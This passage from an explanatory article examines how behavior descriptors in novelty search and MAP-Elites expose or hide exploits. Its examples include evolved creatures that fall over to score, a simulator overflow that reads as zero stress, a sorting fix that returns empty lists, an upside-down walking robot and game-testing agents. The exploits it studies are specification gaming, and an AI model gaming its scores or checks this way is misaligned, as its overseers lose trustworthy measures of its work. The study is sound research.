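# How behavior descriptors in novelty search and quality-diversity search reveal or hide exploits

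## Novelty search, MAP-Elites and the behavior descriptor

Novelty search and quality-diversity search are types of search algorithm from evolutionary computation, which solves problems by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions. Novelty search looks for candidates that behave unlike any it has found before, whereas most search algorithms look for the one with the highest score. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of candidates that behave differently from one another, each doing its task as well as possible. Both need a measure of how much two behaviors differ. The designer supplies it through a behavior descriptor, a function that turns what a candidate does into a few numbers or labels. Older papers call this function the behavior characterization.

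### Fitness and deception

A candidate may be the design of a robot, a computer program, or the set of connections in a neural network that steers a robot. To evaluate a candidate, an evolutionary algorithm runs it for a limited time, usually in a simulator. A fitness function then scores the outcome, for example by the distance a legged robot walked before it fell. The algorithm copies the candidates with the highest scores, makes small random changes to the copies, evaluates them, and repeats the process, often for hundreds of generations.

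The procedure works if fitness rises steadily along the steps to a good solution, but often it does not. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart fails and escaping requires first pushing them together. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows fitness will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This intuitive definition is looser than the older technical one, and it attributes the failure to a fitness function that leads the search in the wrong direction.

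Their main test case is a simulated robot in a maze. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacles, four further sensors act as a compass toward the goal, and a small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. Each candidate is one such network. Its fitness is

f = b_f − d_g

where d_g is the distance between the robot and the goal when time runs out, and b_f is a constant that keeps the score positive. In an open room this score would lead straight to the goal. The harder of their two mazes has dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal with a wall in between. A robot at the end of such a corridor scores well, and the real route takes it through places where it would score much worse. Fitness-driven search solved this maze in 3 runs out of 40. Picking parents at random solved it in 4.

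### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley then ran the same algorithm with the same settings, but they replaced fitness with a score that rewarded each robot for ending its run somewhere new. Their descriptor was the robot's final position, a pair of coordinates, so it did not record the path the robot took to get there.

Write b(x) for the descriptor of a candidate x. The novelty of x, usually written ρ(x), is the mean distance in descriptor space between x and its k nearest neighbors:

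ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(b(x), b(μᵢ)), summed over i = 1, 2, …, k

Here μ₁ is the candidate whose descriptor is closest to that of x, μ₂ is the next closest, and so on up to μₖ. The function dist measures the distance between two descriptors, which in the maze is the square of the straight-line distance. The designer sets k by experiment, and Lehman and Stanley used 15. (Lehman and Stanley print the sum from i = 0, which would give one term too many. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) starts it at 1, as here.) With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbors ended 3, 4 and 5 units away has a novelty of (9 + 16 + 25)/3, or about 16.7, while a robot in a crowded corner, with three others 1 unit away, has a novelty of 1.

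The neighbors come from the current population, which numbered 250 in the maze, and from the archive, a stored record of earlier candidates. In Lehman and Stanley's version, a candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold when the search finds it. The usual explanation for the archive is that it stops the search from going in circles, because without it a region would look new again as soon as the population had left. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, think this explanation is incomplete. They argue that returning to explored regions is often useful and that the archive can even make it possible. They conclude from small worked examples that a key effect of the archive is to offset biases in exploration, some of which come from a poor behavior descriptor.

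In each generation, the most novel candidates breed. The program uses the goal only to decide when to stop, which it does once a robot ends within five units of it. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. Novelty search and fitness-driven search both solved the easier maze in every run, but fitness-driven search took three times as many evaluations.

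Novelty search works in this maze because many different networks bring the robot to the same spot, so there are far fewer end points to explore than networks. The outer walls limit the end points further. Once robots have filled the dead ends, the places that are still new lie along the real route. The fitness function and the novelty score also both use the robot's final position. The fitness function compares it with the goal, and the novelty score compares it with the final positions of other robots.

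Much therefore depends on the choice of final position as the descriptor, and a person made that choice. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) explains that the space in which novelty search measures difference is designed by hand and requires prior knowledge of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes the stronger objection that the exploration and diversity a search achieves then depend on the designer's beliefs.

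### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not directly reward quality. Once a robot has reached the goal, nothing in the score favors a better way of reaching it. Adding a single fitness score for all candidates creates a different problem, because the kinds of candidate for which the task is easiest crowd out the rest. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, repeat Lehman and Stanley's comparison to butterflies and bacteria having to compete with bears and badgers on speed. Quality-diversity search avoids this problem by letting candidates compete only with others whose descriptors are similar. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, add that it treats every part of descriptor space as equally important, including the parts where even the best candidate does badly.

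Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites ("multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites") is the standard quality-diversity algorithm. One of their test problems was designing soft robots in a 10 × 10 × 10 block of small cubes, each empty or filled with muscle, soft tissue or stiff "bone". Fitness was the distance a robot covered in ten simulated seconds. The descriptor had two numbers, the percentage of bone and the percentage of cubes filled. Both describe the robot's body rather than its movements, but the field calls either kind a descriptor. Mouret and Clune divided each number's range into 128 steps, giving a grid of 16,384 cells that each hold one robot.

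The algorithm starts by generating some random candidates, evaluating them and putting each in the cell where its descriptor falls. If two land in the same cell, the fitter one stays. It then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent. The algorithm chooses one of the filled cells at random and takes the candidate in it.
2. Vary it. The algorithm copies the parent and changes the copy at random, sometimes mixing in parts of a second parent.
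3. Evaluate the newcomer. One evaluation yields both its fitness f(x) and its descriptor b(x).
4. Find the cell in which b(x) falls.
5. Compare. If the cell is empty, the newcomer moves in. If the cell has an occupant, the newcomer replaces it only if the newcomer is fitter. The algorithm discards the loser.

The grid is both the archive and the population. Fitness doesn't affect which parent breeds. It matters only in the fifth step, when a new robot is compared with the one already in the cell that its descriptor assigns it to. A slow robot can therefore survive for the whole run if nothing faster reaches its cell. Among robots that filled about three quarters of the block, Mouret and Clune found a quick, flexible two-legged one that they liken to a rabbit and, at a higher percentage of bone, a slow one that resembles a turtle with a heavy shell. Neither could displace the other because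 they were in different cells. In this test MAP-Elites filled much more of the grid than two conventional evolutionary algorithms did, although its best robot was not significantly faster than theirs. Mouret and Clune call the paper a preliminary draft, and some of the runs had not finished when it appeared.

The search cannot aim at a particular cell, because nobody knows in advance how a given change to a candidate will affect its descriptor. Some cells stay empty for that reason, and others because nothing could fill them, as when physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight. Some later variants replace the grid with an unstructured archive and, as *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) describes, again measure a candidate's novelty by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbors. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), most current variants share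 the same basic loop and differ only in how they produce the new candidate in the second step.

### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers commonly report two figures for a finished archive. Coverage is the share of its cells that are filled. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that it is possible to fill, so that an algorithm does not lose marks for missing robots that cannot exist, while *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* takes the plain fraction of the grid. Coverage takes no account of how good the candidates are. The QD-score of Pugh and colleagues does, by adding up the fitness of the best candidate in every filled cell:

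QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_t

where t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the highest fitness found in cell i, or zero if the cell is empty. Fitness must not be negative, or the designer must first transform it so that it is not. Otherwise, as *Quality-Diversity with Limited Resources* (2024) notes, the total could fall as the search went on: a poor candidate in a new cell would count against the archive.

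An archive can fill every cell and still score far below the maximum. Pugh and colleagues tested MAP-Elites in a maze with a descriptor that recorded which of the four compass directions the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its trial, which gives 4⁵, or 1,024, cells. A robot that reached the goal was worth 1,000 points, so a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. Most of the 20 runs ended between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three ended at 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although each had filled every cell. Many of the cells held robots that had driven around inside a dead end for the whole trial while facing the required directions.

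The QD-score showed what coverage missed, partly because the researchers didn't compute it with the straight-line distance that had guided the search. They used the length of the shortest drivable path to the goal, so being close to the goal through a wall did not count. Most projects have no such second measure. Their QD-score is computed from the same fitness function and descriptor that steered the search, so it shares any flaws in them.

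### Exploits and where they come from

An exploit is a strategy that scores well, or reaches new behavior, in a way the designer did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them, and many of the surprises were exploits.

Some exploits come from a faulty fitness function. In 1994 Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or a snake-like crawl, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, because a long fall gave them a high average speed. The simulator computed the fall correctly, but a creature could score well without walking. In another case, a program-repair system had to fix faulty sorting code, and its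 tests checked whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted.

Others come from a faulty simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a fitness function that rewarded low mechanical stress. Evolution quickly produced seemingly near-perfect solutions. They applied forces so large that the stored value overflowed to zero, and the simulator reported no stress. Changing the fitness function would not have corrected the simulator's arithmetic.

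Lehman, Clune and colleagues sort their stories into four groups. Two cover faults in the fitness function and the simulator, but none covers a faulty behavior descriptor. Novelty search and MAP-Elites use a descriptor, unlike an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and it can be wrong even when the fitness function and simulator are sound. Doncieux and colleagues compare two descriptors for the maze robot, its final position and its final orientation. A robot that turns on the spot can end up facing any direction without exploring the maze. If orientation were divided into cells, such robots could fill them all and reach 100 percent coverage, even if the simulator and fitness function had no faults.

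In practice, the three faults overlap. The same evaluation produces both the descriptor and the fitness score. Doncieux and colleagues point out that the descriptor also depends on the robot's starting state, the length of the run and the environment. A bug in the simulator can therefore change a candidate's descriptor as well as its score.

### Two questions about descriptors

A behavior descriptor can help reveal an exploit or hide it. During the development of the video game NERO, according to Lehman, Clune and colleagues, evolved robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls by using a little-known bug in the game engine. Suppose that Lehman and Stanley's maze had the same bug. The first robot to climb into an area that no other had entered would receive a very high novelty score, and the search would breed from it. A robot that climbed over a wall to a spot where others had already driven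 would look the same as those robots, because the descriptor records only the end point. Giving the same descriptor to behaviors that differ in a way that matters is called conflation. For an exploit to be discovered, the search has to reach it, the archive has to keep it, and a person or a program has to recognize it. The descriptor affects all three steps. In MAP-Elites, for instance, a wall-climber would replace an ordinary driver in the same cell if it had a higher fitness, and would be discarded without a record if it had a lower one.

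The robot that turns on the spot suggests that a search can also exploit the descriptor itself, raising the measured difference between candidates without adding the kind of difference the designer wanted. If this happens generally, the descriptor is a second specification, alongside the fitness function, that a search can satisfy without producing what the designer intended.

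## Which strategies a descriptor counts as the same

Different behaviors often have the same behavior descriptor because a descriptor is so short. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) describes a descriptor as a projection of a candidate's effects onto chosen dimensions. Behaviors that differ only in other dimensions therefore get the same descriptor. A descriptor thus sorts behaviors into classes, and candidates within a class can be distinguished only by fitness, which novelty search doesn't use.

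In MAP-Elites, each cell is a class with a sharp boundary. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) points out that dividing descriptor space into cells turns a list of numbers into a category. The descriptor becomes a list with a 1 for the candidate's own cell and a 0 for every other cell. Two candidates on either side of a boundary belong to different classes, however close their original numbers were. Novelty search separates classes less sharply, because candidates with similar descriptors lower each other's novelty, and the effect grows as the descriptors get closer.

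Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, attribute conflation to the fact that a descriptor is usually not injective, so two different behaviors can produce the same output. Mouret and Clune note that infinitely many designs may belong to one cell, since many blueprints give a robot of the same height, weight and energy use. Whether the difference between two designs in a cell matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants robots at the goal may not care how they got there, but someone checking the simulator for bugs does. Researchers cannot decide whether it matters from the descriptor alone. *Agent Spaces* observes that they can compare descriptors by the diversity of the behaviors they lead to, but have to measure that diversity with one of those descriptors or with some other notion of behavior.

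### Features

Most designers record only a few features of behavior. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) lists descriptors from earlier robotics studies, many of which described where things were at the end of a trial or averaged a quantity over the whole trial. The descriptor for a ball-collecting robot was the final positions of the balls, recorded as eight numbers. These numbers would be the same for a robot that carried the balls into place and one that sent them there through a fault in the simulated collisions.

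They say that a descriptor should capture the details that matter for the task and as little else as possible, but they warn that the experimenter may not know beforehand which details those are. This is a particular problem with exploits, because a designer chooses features with some strategies in mind, and an exploit is a strategy the designer did not anticipate. Nobody may have had a reason to record the feature that would distinguish it.

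One method derives features from a formal description of the robots and objects in the task, so it relies less on intuition. In one test of the method, a group of robots had to leave through a gate that closes shortly after the first robot passes. The feature most informative about fitness was whether the gate was closing at the end of the trial. The hand-made descriptor did not include this feature, yet it still led to slightly fitter robots. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed if people judge a descriptor only by the fitness of the results.

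The choice of features also affects which strategies the search finds. In the swarm experiments of Gomes and colleagues, seven robots scattered over a square arena had to gather in one place. Every five seconds, one descriptor recorded the robots' average distance from the center of the swarm, and another recorded the number of separate clusters. With the distance descriptor, novelty search often evolved robots that used the walls, for example by following a wall and then turning off through the middle of the arena. With the cluster descriptor, it evolved robots that followed one another until they formed a single moving file. The average distance does not show whether the robots are in clusters, and the number of clusters does not show how far apart the clusters are. The researchers consider this conflation one of the main reasons for the different results.

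### Resolution and range

The designer also has to decide how finely to measure each feature. Lehman and Stanley tested this in their hard maze by laying a grid over it and giving the same descriptor to all robots that ended in the same square. They tried 24 grids, from 2 × 2 squares up to 2²⁴ × 2²⁴, about the precision with which the computer stored the original coordinates. Only the two coarsest grids made much difference. The worst was the 4 × 4 grid, whose 16 squares were still enough to solve the maze, though this took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with the original descriptor. They explain that the grid merges only places that are close together, so distant places still look distant.

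A grid that is fine enough for solving a task can be too coarse for finding exploits. If a collision bug let a robot stop inside a wall of the maze, the 4 × 4 grid would give it the same descriptor as robots in the adjacent corridor. High resolution helped in Mouret and Clune's map of soft robots, which divided the percentage of the block that a robot filled into 128 steps of less than one percentage point each. A thin strip of unusually fast robots stood out at about 7 percent. They were upright sheets one cube thick, which moved faster than thicker robots because of what Mouret and Clune call a quirk of the simulator. With only ten steps, the sheets would have shared a column with every robot that filled up to a tenth of the block, and readers of the map might have concluded only that small robots are fast.

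Making each of two features ten times finer gives a hundred times as many cells to fill, and Mouret and Clune recommend setting the resolution by preference or by the available computing power. They also describe a version of MAP-Elites that starts with large cells and splits them during the run. A candidate that was replaced while the cells were large does not return when they split, even if it would then have had its own cell. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) mentions two other ways of drawing the cells. One moves the boundaries according to the behaviors found so far, so two strategies can share a cell early in a run and not later. The other uses irregular cells (a Voronoi tessellation), which makes descriptors with many features practical.

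A grid also needs limits. A percentage has natural limits, but a distance or a speed does not, so the designer picks a range, and the program needs a rule for values outside it. It can discard the candidate or clip the value to the nearest end of the range. Clipping distances at 500 meters would put a robot that drove 510 meters in the same cell as one that a simulator bug had thrown 50 kilometers, while discarding would remove both. Either rule can hide a bug, because an absurd value may be the clearest sign of one. The designer could widen the range, but only after learning that some values fall outside it. Mouret and Clune list the inability to add new types of cell during a run as a drawback of MAP-Elites.

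Novelty search can run without limits on behavior, but it may then solve the task less often. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that robots could drive off into unlimited empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, down from nearly all of them. A robot could always end somewhere new by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Fitness-driven search did no better, solving it in 2 of 100 runs.

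### Averages and missing values

A descriptor that averages over time loses the order of events. Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, tested the effect of this on three robots that had to share one charging station. They averaged the robots' sensor and motor readings over the whole 250 seconds, over ten periods of 25 seconds, or over fifty periods of 5 seconds. Using fifty periods led to significantly fitter robots than using one. In a task where robots only had to gather, the number of periods made no significant difference. They suggest this is because robots sharing a charger must first find the station and then take turns, and a single average does not capture that sequence. A long average would also hide an exploit made up of ordinary actions in an unusual order.

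A descriptor can omit brief events entirely. Gomes and Christensen also tried a descriptor that counted how often the robots were in each combination of sensor and motor readings, and they deleted every combination that took up less than 1 percent of the time. They report that this hardly affected accuracy, because the robots spent 99 percent of their time in about a tenth of the combinations they visited. This suggests that the shortened descriptor still captures typical behavior. But for three robots over 250 seconds, 1 percent is 7.5 seconds of robot time, so a faulty collision that lasted one second would not appear in the descriptor directly, although its consequences might.

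Averaging over robots or repeated trials raises similar problems. Gomes and Christensen warn that averaging the behavior of robots doing different jobs can give a meaningless result. They also tested every controller from ten random starting positions and, for most of their descriptors, averaged the ten results. This makes the descriptor less dependent on luck, but a trick that works from only one of the ten positions changes the average by a tenth of its effect in that trial.

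Filling in missing values can give two different strategies the same descriptor. In a second experiment, Lehman and Stanley used a simulated two-legged robot and a descriptor that recorded its position on the ground once per second for 15 seconds. If the robot fell, the trial ended early, and they filled in the remaining positions with the place where it fell. A robot that fell after three seconds therefore had the same descriptor as one that took the same path for three seconds and then stood still for twelve.

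Leaving out the missing values can also merge different behaviors. Gomes and colleagues studied a larger version of the charging task, with five robots. The simpler of their two descriptors consisted of the number of robots alive at the end and the robots' average energy while alive. Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used 5 units per second at rest and 10 at full speed. If no robot recharges, all five die after 100 seconds at full speed or 200 seconds at rest. In both cases, no robots survive and their energy falls steadily from full to empty, averaging half of full while they are alive, so the descriptor is the same. The fitness function averages energy over the full 250 seconds, so it gives the motionless robots twice the score. Standing still to save energy was one of the strategies on which fitness-driven search got stuck.

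### Why a search needs conflation

A descriptor that preserved every difference would make the search impractical. Lehman and Stanley point out that their algorithm can keep adding connections to a network, so the number of possible networks is effectively infinite. Rewarding every difference between networks would be like trying them all. Conflation prevents this, as it did in the maze, and the laws of physics further limit the number of behaviors. For example, once a search has found the simple ways for a two-legged robot to fall, the robot can do something new only by staying upright longer. Gomes and Christensen agree that many behaviors have to share a descriptor for the search to be viable, but add that too much conflation can prevent some solutions from evolving.

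The evidence on how much detail a search can handle is mixed. Lehman and Stanley recorded the maze robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the maze about as quickly. But in the five-robot charging task, adding two features, the robots' average speed and average distance from the station, significantly lowered fitness. The search found many combinations of speed and distance, but in nearly all of them at most one robot survived.

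Lehman and Stanley think they got their result because the algorithm starts with small networks, which produce simple behaviors first. Gomes and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. In their gathering task, a long list of measurements did not hurt the search, because a robot cannot jump across the arena and so each measurement limits the next. Each of 200 positions along one path limits the next in the same way. But speed and distance from the charger can vary freely without any robot staying alive. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to how hard the search will be. The number of new behaviors that are easy to reach but useless for the task seems to matter more.

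Leaving speed and distance out of the descriptor helped the search but reduced the variety of good solutions. In one strategy, a robot charged up, moved a short distance away and stayed almost still until it needed energy again. Gomes and colleagues considered this one of the most interesting solutions, because it exploits the fact that robots use less energy at rest. It appeared less often with the simpler descriptor. An exploit that differed from ordinary behavior only in speed would also have appeared less often.

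Which behaviors a descriptor merges also matters. In another test, Lehman and Stanley used fitness itself as the descriptor in the maze, so robots that ended at the same distance from the goal counted as the same, even if they were on opposite sides of a wall. Novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. They conclude that merging behaviors is harmful when it hides stepping stones, the intermediate behaviors from which a solution can develop, and that it is probably better to merge behaviors that differ only in ways unrelated to the objective. This advice is sound for reaching a goal but can be bad for finding exploits. For example, a wall-climbing robot's route is irrelevant to reaching the exit but may be the only evidence of the exploit.

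### Reached, kept, recognized

Suppose that a MAP-Elites run produces an exploit. What happens next depends on the exploit's cell, its score and whatever is already there. If an honest strategy is one that does the task as the designer intended, there are four possibilities:

1. The exploit lands in a cell that no honest strategy occupies, and it stays there unless something fitter arrives.
2. It lands in the same cell as an honest strategy, scores higher and displaces it.
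3. It lands in an occupied cell and does not score higher than the occupant, so the algorithm discards it.
4. Its descriptor lies outside the range. The program either discards it or clips the value and moves it to a cell at the edge, where one of the first three outcomes follows.

The second outcome is more likely than the third for a scoring loophole, because a loophole scores well by definition. A coarse descriptor will therefore tend to remove legitimate strategies from the archive rather than loopholes. When a loophole is replaced, it is usually by a higher-scoring loophole. The third outcome is a greater risk for exploits that produce new behavior without a high score, as a wall-climbing robot might.

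Novelty search has no cells, so an exploit's survival depends on the rule for adding candidates to the archive. Lehman and Stanley's threshold favors unusual descriptors. Gomes and colleagues instead added each candidate with a probability of 2 percent, regardless of its novelty. Their gathering task had 200 candidates in each of 250 generations, so about 1,000 of 50,000 would enter the archive. Even a unique exploit had a 98 percent chance of being left out, although its descendants could survive in the population while they were novel enough to breed.

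A search reaches an exploit when it evaluates a candidate that uses the exploit. The archive keeps the exploit as long as it contains such a candidate. Both can happen without anyone recognizing the exploit.

The candidates an algorithm keeps also affect which ones it finds later, because they become the parents of new candidates. Mouret and Clune traced a sample of the candidates in one archive to their parents and found that most parents came from nearby cells and none from more than halfway across the grid. The strategy kept in a cell therefore strongly influences what the search tries nearby.

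Designers can keep more exploits without changing the descriptor. Mouret and Clune suggest a variant of MAP-Elites that stores more than one candidate per cell. A program can also log every candidate it evaluates, as theirs did for the algorithms they compared with MAP-Elites. A full log contains every exploit the search has reached, but someone still has to find them among thousands of ordinary candidates.

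### An invented example: the cleaning robot

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A cleaning robot works in a room that contains 100 units of dirt, and it earns one point for each unit that its sensor registers as picked up. The designer wants a clean room. Suppose that the search reaches five strategies, two honest ones (H1 and H2) and three exploits (E1, E2 and E3):

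| Strategy | What the robot does | Meters driven | Score | Dirt left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Sweeps part of the room | 220 | 70 | 30 |
| H2 | Sweeps most of the room | 420 | 90 | 10 |
| E1 | Dumps dirt and collects it again | 210 | 300 | 80 |
| E2 | Stands still and triggers the sensor | 0 | 150 | 100 |
| E3 | Circles a patch that it keeps making dirty again | 600 | 95 | 60 |

Descriptor A is the distance driven, from 0 to 500 meters in five equal bins, and the program clips larger values to 500. Descriptor B is the dirt left at the end, from 0 to 100 units in four equal bins. MAP-Elites would treat the strategies as follows:

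| Strategy | Cell under A | Result under A | Cell under B | Result under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 200–300 m | Displaced by E1 | 25–50 units | Kept |
| H2 | 400–500 m | Displaced by E3 | 0–25 units | Kept |
| E1 | 200–300 m | Kept | 75–100 units | Kept |
| E2 | 0–100 m | Kept | 75–100 units | Loses to E1 |
| E3 | 400–500 m (clipped) | Kept | 50–75 units | Kept |

Under A, the archive ends up with all three exploits and neither honest strategy. The usual measures, coverage and QD-score, would not reveal this because the exploits raise both. With only H1 and H2, the archive would cover 2 of 5 cells and have a QD-score of 160. With the exploits, it covers 3 of 5 and has a QD-score of 545. Under B, the archive keeps both honest strategies and loses only E2, which shares a cell with a higher-scoring exploit. Using A and B together gives 5 × 4 = 20 cells and keeps all five strategies, but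 the search then has four times as many cells to explore as with A alone, and these strategies fill only a quarter of them.

Small changes to A would alter the result. If the program discarded values above 500 meters instead of clipping them, E3 would disappear and H2 would keep its cell. If the bins were 10 meters wide instead of 100, H1 and E1 would fall into neighboring cells and both would survive. They would still look like two similar robots, because a finer grid adds no information about dirt.

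Averaging over trials could make different strategies look the same. A robot that behaved like H2 in half of its trials and like E2 in the other half would average 210 meters, the same distance as E1, without driving 210 meters in any trial. Undefined values could also mislead. If the designer added points per meter as a feature, calculating it for E2 would require dividing 150 by zero. A program that recorded the result as 0 would list E2 among the least efficient robots, even though E2 scores without driving.

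Novelty search can treat the same exploits differently. This example assumes that H1 and H2 are the only earlier candidates, that k = 1, so only the nearest neighbor counts, and that distance is the plain difference between values. Under A, E1's nearest neighbor is H1, and its novelty is 220 − 210 = 10, or 2 percent of the range. Under B, its novelty is 80 − 30 = 50, or half of the range. Novelty search with A would therefore give E1 little reward, while MAP-Elites with A would keep it for its high score. Under B, E2 has a novelty of 70, the highest of the three exploits, but MAP-Elites would discard it after finding E1.

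The archive from descriptor B also makes the exploits easier to recognize. E1 is in the cell for 75 to 100 units of dirt left, so it removed at most 25 units, yet it has 300 points. E3 removed at most 50 units and has 95 points. A simple program could detect both by comparing the score with the amount of dirt removed. Under A, E1 is in the cell for robots that drove between 200 and 300 meters, where it looks like a good sweeper that covers a moderate distance. Someone who remembered that the room held only 100 units might still question a score of 300, but E3's score of 95 would pass that check, and E3 would look like the best long-distance sweeper.

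## Exploits that a descriptor brought into view

### A cell that should have stayed empty

The best-known case involves a six-legged robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted the robot to keep walking after an injury such as the loss of a leg. Before any damage, they ran MAP-Elites in a simulator to collect different gaits. The damaged robot then tried a few of these gaits, used each result to revise its predictions for similar ones, and settled on one that still worked. This took about a minute on a physical robot with missing, shortened or unpowered legs.

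The descriptor had six numbers, each giving the share of time that one leg touched the ground. The simulator checked for contact every 30 milliseconds during a five-second trial, and fitness was the distance the robot covered in a set direction. The program sorted each number into one of five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. This descriptor suited the purpose because a robot with a broken leg needs a gait that hardly uses that leg, and such gaits lie in the cells where the leg's number is low.

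Because the grid contained every combination of its levels, one of its 15,625 cells was for a robot that moved with all six feet off the ground, although nobody specifically wanted such a gait. The team thought nothing could fill this cell, but MAP-Elites did. In the video, the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The descriptor value was correct, because the feet stayed off the ground while the simulator was measuring. The simulator excluded the first few tenths of a second so that the value would reflect the steady gait and not the starting position, which gave the robot time to turn over. An elbow is part of a leg, so the simulator must have counted contact by the feet only, and a value of 0 did not mean that the robot was not using its legs. The team had wrongly believed that a robot cannot walk without its feet and that the cell therefore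 had to stay empty.

The elbow-walker did not compete with robots that walk on their feet, because those robots belong in other cells. If the descriptor had been the average contact of all six feet, divided into five equal bins, the elbow-walker would have shared a cell with every robot whose feet touched the ground only briefly, and a faster one could have displaced it.

The cell also made the gait easy to notice. A finished archive held about 13,000 gaits, too many to watch them all, but the team had a reason to watch one in a cell that should have been empty. This only works if the grid includes cells that look impossible to fill. If a designer had removed them beforehand to save effort, the archive would have had no place for the elbow-walking gait.

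Other descriptors might not have exposed the gait, even if they worked about as well for finding fast gaits. Cully and colleagues tried ten alternatives, as well as random selections of six numbers from the full list of 63, and the damaged robots recovered about equally well with most of them. One alternative recorded how often the body's pitch, roll and yaw angles were positive and how often they were negative, ignoring tilts of less than about 0.9 degrees. Because it used only the sign of each angle, a robot on its back with a roll of 170 degrees would have the same roll values as one leaning 2 degrees to the same side. An archive built with this descriptor could therefore contain an upside-down robot without any cell's values showing that it was upside down.

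The elbow gait is a mild exploit. The robot did move, and the gait might be useful to a robot with damaged feet. It counts as an exploit only because the robot reached a new behavior by a route that its designers had ruled out. The gait might also have been hard to measure on the physical robot, because the tracking cameras could report a distance that was wrong by several meters when damage made the robot flip over. Cully and colleagues therefore set every distance below zero or above two meters to zero. Flipping over as part of the gait would presumably have caused the same error, so the simulator could reward a gait that the real equipment could not measure reliably.

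In another experiment with MAP-Elites, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily within a limited area. Instead, the search found a way to strike the box so that the box forced the fingers apart and lodged between them. The arm could then carry it to a wide range of positions. The search rewarded putting the box in new places, so it favored any trick that extended the arm's reach.

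### Upside-down walking without a descriptor

A search can also reach an upside-down gait without using a descriptor. In *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites Against Proximal Policy Optimization on Locomotion Tasks*, Brych and Cully (2020) compared MAP-Elites with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, on a simulated robot of the same design. Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error, making actions that lead to more reward more likely. PPO also limits how much the controller can change in one update. It works on one controller at a time and has no archive. The reward was again the distance walked in five seconds.

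Their first controller received only the time within a one-second cycle and could not sense the robot's body. They report that with this controller, PPO "quite often" produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked upside down, but they give no count. They describe the gait as a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though better ones exist. They also link it to the robot's shape, in which the lower legs extend above the knee joints. Upside-down walking may therefore be easy to discover with this body, whatever the search algorithm.

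Once the controller could sense the angles of the robot's 18 joints, PPO produced fast gaits, including a gallop, and the typical distance rose from about 1.5 meters to 6.6. This suggests that a search guided only by reward will reveal an upside-down gait if it gets stuck on one, but will abandon that gait if it finds something faster. MAP-Elites can keep such a gait in either case, provided the gait has its own cell.

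An archive can keep a gait that no one examines. In the MAP-Elites half of the comparison, the descriptor was again foot contact, with four bins per leg in the final settings. One archive held 4,096 controllers, which filled all 4⁶ cells, including the one for the least contact by all six feet. Brych and Cully describe other gaits from their MAP-Elites runs, such as one they call "tiptoe". They judged each archive mainly by its best robot, and their lowest bin covered contact for anything up to a quarter of the trial, so a robot in that bin is less surprising than one in a cell labeled "never".

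The comparison weakens the claim that the six-legged robot reached the elbow gait only because the grid had a cell for it. But it is not conclusive, because the simulator and controllers were different and nobody measured how often the feet of PPO's upside-down robots touched the ground. An archive does seem to help a search reach more kinds of gait. In a test by Cully and colleagues, 20 million random controllers filled 55 percent of the grid, while MAP-Elites filled 83 percent with the same number of evaluations by making new controllers from the ones it had stored.

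### Rewarding new ways to score in NHL 26

A search that follows reward alone may also find the same exploit repeatedly. Researchers at the video game company Electronic Arts had this problem in the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers look for ways to score that beat the computer-controlled goalie too reliably, and must repeat the work whenever developers change the goalie or the game. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of this testing on a development version of the game.

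A program, or agent, controlled one attacker against the goalie, using the same buttons and sticks as a human player. It could act only on every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements, so that it could not succeed through superhuman reactions. During training, the agent earned a reward for each goal, with extra rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots with a good chance of scoring.

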